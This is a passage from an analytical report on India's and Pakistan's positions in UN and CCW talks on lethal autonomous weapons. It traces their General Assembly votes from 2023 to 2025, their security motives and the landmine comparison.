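The principles are weak evidence of what India wanted in 2018. Gill spoke for the group as its chair, and he would soon have lost the consensus he needed if he had pushed his own government's line. Pakistan, the United States and Austria also consented to every sentence of the principles.

India's later use of the guiding principles is better evidence. Ray said in 2024 that they contained "a powerful norm", that autonomous weapons are not exempt from humanitarian law, and proposed them as the basis for a political instrument. The principles suited India, which preferred shared understandings to a treaty, because it could endorse all of them without giving up any weapon.

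After his chairmanship, Gill suggested keeping the principles as a core and adding understandings on weapons reviews and the quality of human involvement. Governments would implement these nationally and compare their experience in Geneva. India's own proposals in 2025 and 2026 are similar. Gill may have brought Indian thinking to his role as chair, Indian officials may have adopted ideas from the process he ran, or both.

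### Military programmes, China and control over the rules

India has a military reason to avoid a broad ban. Bhatt and Bharadwaj, writing for the think tank Carnegie India, call developing autonomous weapons a crucial military priority. They point to India's remote and mountainous borders, and to places where an enemy can cut off information or attack the operators. A remotely piloted drone is of little use once an enemy jams its radio link, but an autonomous one can keep operating.

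Their examples of existing systems are less persuasive because none of them chooses people to kill. One dispenses countermeasures, another tows artillery guns, and a third, the SeaGuardian drone that India sent to assess a hijacked ship in the Arabian Sea, is remotely piloted. The defence ministry did set up a task force on military AI in February 2018, while Gill was chairing the talks, and the army displayed a swarm of 75 drones in January 2021. This suggests that India is protecting its option to have autonomous weapons more than a weapon it already relies on.

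Competition with China makes the option more valuable. Indian delegates do not name China in these statements, but they often say that states "inhabit different security realities". China's 2018 definition covers only fully autonomous weapons that nobody can terminate once they are in action. It excludes any weapon with an off switch, so China could accept a ban on LAWS and give up almost nothing. If India read the same treaty more broadly, it would be at a disadvantage on a disputed border. India therefore has a real reason to insist on definitions first, although its own are also narrow enough to exempt many weapons. It also has the same reason to want China in any treaty as Pakistan has to want India in it.

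India's dislike of rules made without it goes back much further. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers only states that tested before 1967. India refused to join, and after its first test in 1974 a group of supplier countries began coordinating restrictions on nuclear exports. This history helps explain why Indian diplomats repeatedly demand that states not "stigmatise" technology or restrict access to it. *India and the Global LAWS Debates*, published by IDSA, a think tank that the defence ministry funds, also treats technological independence as something India must safeguard in these talks.

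India seems to take the same attitude to texts with no legal force. It did not endorse the call to action at the 2023 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or the American-led political declaration on military AI. Both assume that armies will use AI. India also attended the 2026 summit but, like the United States and China, did not sign its declaration, according to DICS's *Military AI Governance* (2026), a page for Indian civil-service candidates. Yet India says it would accept a political instrument in the CCW. The difference may be partly due to the texts' contents, but it is probably also because India can block what it dislikes in the CCW.

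Bhatt and Bharadwaj offer the kinder explanation that the expert group has the technical knowledge and includes the armies whose cooperation any rules would need. That is a good argument for the CCW. They also suggest that India may distrust the General Assembly because its resolutions are often not binding. This motive is less convincing, since India wants a non-binding instrument for now.

### The landmine comparison

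India's policy on anti-personnel landmines follows a similar pattern. India told the First Committee in November 2025 that it was committed to eliminating these mines eventually, but that doing so would be much easier once affordable alternatives could serve the same defensive purpose. It has not joined the 1997 treaty that bans them, but attends the treaty's meetings as an observer. It has accepted the CCW's milder protocol on mines, which it praises for taking into account the defence needs of states with long borders.

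India has taken the milder rules on mines seriously. It says it has stopped making mines that detectors cannot find, has made its existing ones detectable, and observes a moratorium on exports. It also told the CCW in 2024 that it had trained more than 800 people from other countries in mine clearance and explosives disposal over the previous decade. So there is some reason to expect that India would comply with a limited CCW protocol on autonomous weapons if it accepted one. But India is still waiting for alternatives to mines almost thirty years after the mine ban, which suggests that its "premature" objection on autonomous weapons could also last a long time.

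The two policies could conflict, because India might need autonomous weapons to give up mines. One possible substitute for a minefield is a line of sensors connected to guns, which would be an autonomous weapon if the guns fired without an operator.

Like India, Pakistan has stayed out of the mine ban and joined the CCW protocol on landmines. The two governments agree on landmines, which both armies already have. They disagreed about autonomous weapons at a time when neither had much to give up but India was more likely to be able to build them.

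### India in Geneva in 2026

India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, addressed the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 (News On AIR, 2026). He presented India's domestic framework for judging whether military AI is trustworthy, and said that humans would make any decision to use India's nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan agree on this last point. NDTV reported that an Indian delegate at another UN session that year offered the framework as a model for wider talks, and said that discussion of autonomous weapons must stay grounded in "operational realities" and respect national jurisdictions.

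Pressure for a treaty was growing. According to Varella, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft rose from over 40 to over 70 during the expert group's March session. Some delegations resisted language on human control because it does not appear in existing law. Pakistan replied that the test should be whether the safeguards could meet the challenges of this century. India had been more cautious the previous September, wanting to keep to what the group had already agreed.

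At the preparatory meeting in September 2026, India asked the review conference to endorse the group's new text. India's ambassador called the text a "strong and carefully balanced foundation", according to the United Nations transcript. But India wanted the group to "continue deliberations", with enough time and a chance for states to compare how they were applying the principles at home. It warned again against parallel mandates. The United States also proposed voluntary exchanges on national practice. Responding to the general case for more discussion, Austria's delegate said another deliberative mandate would not resolve any of the outstanding issues.

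The November decision gave India much of what it had asked for, since the work stays in the CCW and the instrument's legal form is still open. But the commitment to develop an instrument within two years goes further than the open-ended deliberation India had proposed.

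## How the two states voted in the General Assembly from 2023

Pakistan voted for the General Assembly's first two resolutions on autonomous weapons, in 2023 and 2024. India opposed the first, abstained on the second and supported the third in the First Committee in 2025. Vote totals in the First Committee and the full Assembly differ because attendance varies and a few delegations change their votes. In the table, "not found" means that no record of the state's vote was found.

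| Resolution | Stage | For–against–abstaining | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | First Committee, 1 November | 164–5–8 | Against | For |
| 78/241 (2023) | Full Assembly, 22 December | 152–4–11 | Against | For |
| 79/62 (2024) | First Committee, 5 November | 161–3–13 | Abstained | Not found |
| 79/62 (2024) | Full Assembly, 2 December | 166–3–15 | Abstained | For |
| 80/57 (2025) | First Committee, 6 November | 156–5–8 | For | Not found |
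| 80/57 (2025) | Full Assembly, 1 December | 164–6–7 | Not found | Not found |
| 2026 text | First Committee | 163 for | Not found | Not found |
| 2026 text | Full Assembly | Not found | Not found | Not found |

The roll calls in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) and *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) record how both states voted in the Assembly in those years. *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) gives only the total. India probably voted in favour in the Assembly in 2025, as it had in the First Committee 25 days earlier, but delegations sometimes switch between the two votes. In 2023 Niger moved from opposing the draft to abstaining, and Madagascar and South Sudan from supporting it to abstaining. Pakistan very likely voted yes at both stages in 2025, since it had supported every paragraph of the 2023 draft and the whole of the 2024 resolution.

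The 2026 total comes from Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. It is unclear how India and Pakistan voted, and no record of an Assembly vote had been found by early December.

### What each resolution asked for

The 2023 resolution stressed the urgent need to address the concerns these weapons raise, but it asked the UN secretary-general only to collect views and report back, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). The views would come from states, the Red Cross, campaigners, scientists and industry.

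In 2024 the sponsors went further. Their new resolution mandated consultations in New York that included all states for the first time, as Stop Killer Robots reported in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). The consultations, held in 2025, let the more than 60 UN members outside the CCW take part as equals.

In its 2025 resolution, the UN General Assembly noted the New York consultations with appreciation and encouraged "further exchanges" among states, but it did not mandate more consultations or set a place or date for the exchanges. Its main request was that the CCW's members work towards finishing their draft elements of an instrument. It also put the subject on its agenda for 2026.

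None of the three resolutions defines an autonomous weapon, prohibits one or opens treaty negotiations.

### The reasons each state gave

Before voting on the 2023 draft as a whole, the First Committee voted separately on eleven of its paragraphs. India supported one, abstained on seven and opposed three, according to the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 28th meeting* (2023). The three it opposed were all preambular paragraphs, which give a resolution's reasons. India abstained on all four operative paragraphs, which contain the requests, but voted against the draft as a whole. Russia went further, voting against two of the operative paragraphs and telling the Committee that it rejected any treaty or moratorium.

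India cast the only vote against two of the preambular paragraphs. One affirmed that international law, including human rights law, applies to autonomous weapons (148–1–12). The other expressed concern about the weapons' effect on global and regional stability (149–1–13). India, Belarus, Mali, North Korea and Russia voted against a third paragraph, which also concerned human rights.

Ray said in explaining India's vote afterwards that the CCW was the right forum and that its expert group should build on its work by agreeing on definitions. He said parallel mandates would duplicate effort and resources. He also objected that the draft covered more than *lethal* autonomous weapons and used concepts "on which there is no agreement let alone consensus, such as regional stability".

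These reasons hardly required India to vote no, since other states that shared some or all of them abstained or voted in favour. China also objected to a new discussion outside the CCW and to the missing word "lethal", but abstained. Israel abstained for much the same reasons. The United States, Australia, Japan, Poland and South Korea all said that the CCW was the best forum, but voted in favour.

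The complaint about duplication had some merit. South Africa, which supported the draft, abstained on the request for a report because CCW members had already made their views known and the report would be expensive. But a report is very different from a rival negotiation, and Türkiye, which abstained, acknowledged that the sponsors had amended the draft to emphasise the CCW's role.

Pakistan's delegate, named in the record as Sarwani, agreed with India that the expert group should continue its work. He repeated the request Pakistan had made that October for a new CCW protocol, and he welcomed the draft as a way to hear from the wider UN membership. The two governments agreed on the main forum in 2023 but disagreed about whether a discussion in New York would help or harm it.

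Sarwani also gave a reason for Pakistan's attachment to UN forums when he explained its abstention that morning on a resolution about the cluster munitions treaty. He said that, as a matter of principle, Pakistan does not support important arms control treaties that states conclude outside the UN framework. India also abstained on that resolution, and both states abstained on a resolution about the landmine treaty.

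In 2024 India abstained on the resolution as a whole, and its objections changed little. It also abstained on two operative paragraphs because of "parallel mandates and processes". It voted against a preambular paragraph that contained "contentious concepts" and against another on the law, saying that human rights law and international criminal law were not the First Committee's business.

In 2025 India voted in favour and acknowledged the sponsors' efforts "to accommodate our concerns". It repeated that the CCW was the appropriate forum. It reported abstaining on only one paragraph, which affirmed that human rights law applies.

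That last objection is about more than which committee should discuss the subject. India set it out more fully when explaining its vote on a separate resolution about military AI, in the Permanent Mission of India to the UN's *India's Explanations of Vote (POST VOTING) Other Disarmament Measures* (2025). It rejected any "obligations arising out of international human rights law" during armed conflict, and said this also applied to new technologies such as military AI. The International Court of Justice took a different view in 1996, when it advised that the protections of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights do not cease in wartime, although the law of war determines which killings are arbitrary.

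The difference could matter a good deal for autonomous weapons. The law of war generally lets soldiers attack enemy fighters on sight, but human rights law lets police kill only when they have no other way to protect life. A machine that reliably recognised fighters might satisfy the law of war, but it could hardly judge whether an arrest would be enough. India also uses its army against insurgents at home, where it is often unclear which body of law applies, and this may be partly why it wants human rights law kept out of the text. In 2025 the Assembly kept the paragraph by 147 votes to none, with nine abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025).

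### Whether India changed its policy or the sponsors changed the text

India's shift from no to yes could mean that its policy on autonomous weapons softened, or that the sponsors gave it more of what it had wanted all along.

The sponsors' concessions explain the 2025 vote fairly well, and India credited the sponsors in its own statement. They had dropped the mandated New York talks, which were India's main complaint about forum, and the operative paragraphs pointed back to the CCW. The 2025 text refers to "international peace and security" and omits "regional stability", a phrase Ray had singled out in 2023. The paragraph on applicable law no longer mentions international criminal law, and India moved from opposing that paragraph to abstaining on it.

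But concessions cannot explain why India moved from opposing the resolution in 2023 to abstaining in 2024. The sponsors added New York talks in 2024 that India regarded as a parallel process, so if India had cared only about the text, it should have been at least as hostile as before. Other governments seem to have found the 2024 text harder to accept than the 2023 text, since Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine all went from voting in favour to abstaining.

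India again opposed the paragraphs on human rights law and disputed concepts in 2024, but it had apparently become less willing to vote against the whole resolution over them. It may not have wanted to be grouped with the few states voting no. In the Assembly in 2023, only Belarus, Mali and Russia had voted against the resolution with India. In 2024 Mali voted yes, and the only no votes came from Belarus, Russia and North Korea. By abstaining, India could repeat its objections without joining that group, as China had done the year before. No Indian statement gives this as the reason.

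There are also some signs that India's position moved in 2025 in ways the concessions do not explain. Most of the resolution still refers to "autonomous weapons systems" without the word "lethal", which had been one of Ray's complaints. It notes the secretary-general's calls for a legally binding instrument that would prohibit some of these weapons and regulate others. It also asks the CCW's members to finish their work "with a view to future negotiations", in a paragraph that drew more opposition in the First Committee than any other (135–5–13). India reported no abstention on any of these provisions, so it presumably voted for them all.

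India's reference to "future negotiations" is weak evidence that its policy on a treaty had changed. India gave no date for them, and in the same explanation it stressed that the expert group was working "without prejudging" the nature of the instrument. Ten months later, at the Geneva meeting where a change in policy would have been most likely to show, India still wanted the group to continue deliberating. Most likely, India first became less willing to vote no and then received enough concessions to vote yes, while its view of a treaty changed little.

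### What a yes vote does not commit a state to

A government can vote for one of these recommendations and still oppose a treaty. The United States supported the 2023 resolution but told the First Committee that the time was "not right" to begin negotiating a legally binding instrument and that it would not support a parallel process. Australia took the same position. South Korea also voted yes but warned against an "arbitrary deadline".

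India's support for the 2025 text did not commit it to banning any weapon, accepting a particular definition, or stopping any development. Nor did it commit India to agreeing in Geneva, where its consent counts, or to voting the same way again. Poland, for example, voted yes in 2023 and abstained in 2024. The strictest sentence in the resolution reaffirms that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law, which India had already accepted in its own working paper in May 2025.

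Pakistan's votes also required no concessions from it. The resolutions do not contain the ban it called for in 2014 or the protocol it has asked for since. The two governments cast opposite votes in 2023 and very probably the same vote in 2025, but their policies converged much less than that suggests.

Delegates in Geneva can still cite a lopsided vote as evidence of what most governments want, and a state that has supported "future negotiations" will find it a little more awkward to argue that negotiations should never start.

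### Three other votes in 2025

Other resolutions from the same session help show what divides the two states. The broadest covered military AI in general, from planning tools to weapons, and the Assembly adopted it by 167–5–5. India voted in favour in the First Committee but abstained on two paragraphs because of human rights law. It had also supported the first version in November 2024, the same month it abstained on autonomous weapons. India's worry about parallel processes may explain the difference. The CCW had a working group on autonomous weapons but none on military AI as a whole, so discussing it in New York would duplicate less work. No record of Pakistan's vote has turned up, but it had been calling for UN rules on military AI for years and would have had little reason not to support the resolution.

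A narrower resolution dealt with AI in the systems that command nuclear weapons. It demanded that humans keep control and oversight until states have eliminated those weapons, and the Assembly passed it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations named the nine opponents, who included six of the world's nine nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The other three, China, India and Pakistan, did not vote against it, though either India or Pakistan may have abstained. The fact that neither opposed the resolution is consistent with both governments' statements that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

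The two states disagreed openly over Pakistan's annual resolution on conventional arms control at the regional and subregional levels. In 2025 it passed the First Committee by 171–1–3 and the Assembly by 179–1–2, and India cast the only vote against it both times. The Assembly vote in 2024 was 187–1–1, according to Reaching Critical Will.

India gave its reasons in *India's Explanation of Vote (PRE-VOTING) Regional Disarmament Cluster* (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, 2024). Some were procedural. The resolution asked the Conference on Disarmament to consider principles for regional agreements, and India replied that the Conference exists to negotiate global treaties. India also rejected the resolution's central idea, that states in a region should keep their defence capabilities in balance, as "both unrealistic and unacceptable", arguing that states' security concerns "extend beyond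 narrowly defined regions". India did not mention China, but the argument is easy to follow with China in mind, because forces limited to balancing Pakistan's would be far too small to defend India's border with China as well.

India's procedural complaint seems to matter less than the idea of balance. By 2026 the resolution addressed its request to a different body, the UN Disarmament Commission, but India still voted against it, this time with Israel. The First Committee passed the text on 2 November by 180–2–0 (The New Indian Express, *India, Israel vote against UN draft on regional arms control*, 2026). India's delegate, Anmol Sher Bedi, now objected that the Commission had already produced three agreed texts on related subjects, in 1993, 1999 and 2017. He could not see why it needed another round "unless the aim is to keep the UN disarmament machinery busy". *India, Israel vote against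 Pak-backed UN resolution* (Mishra, 2026) reports that India denied coordinating its vote with Israel.

India objects when a text implies that it should measure its forces against Pakistan's, but it does not oppose every Pakistani proposal. In 2025, it let two related Pakistani resolutions pass without a vote, one on regional disarmament and the other on regional confidence-building measures.

The same objection may explain part of India's 2023 vote on autonomous weapons. India was the only state to vote against the paragraph containing the seemingly harmless phrase "regional stability". Pakistan has long argued at the UN that stability in South Asia depends on a conventional balance, and Indian diplomats had good reason to expect that Pakistan would quote the phrase against India. The evidence for this explanation is only circumstantial, since Ray did not mention Pakistan.

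In their voting record, India and Pakistan's sharpest disagreement is over each other. They disagree less about the forum, since both prefer the CCW and differ over what the General Assembly may add to its work. The votes are weak evidence of how far they disagree about autonomy itself, because neither government was voting on whether a missile that chooses which tanks to attack should be legal. India's 2025 working paper and Pakistan's calls for a prohibition still differ considerably on that question.
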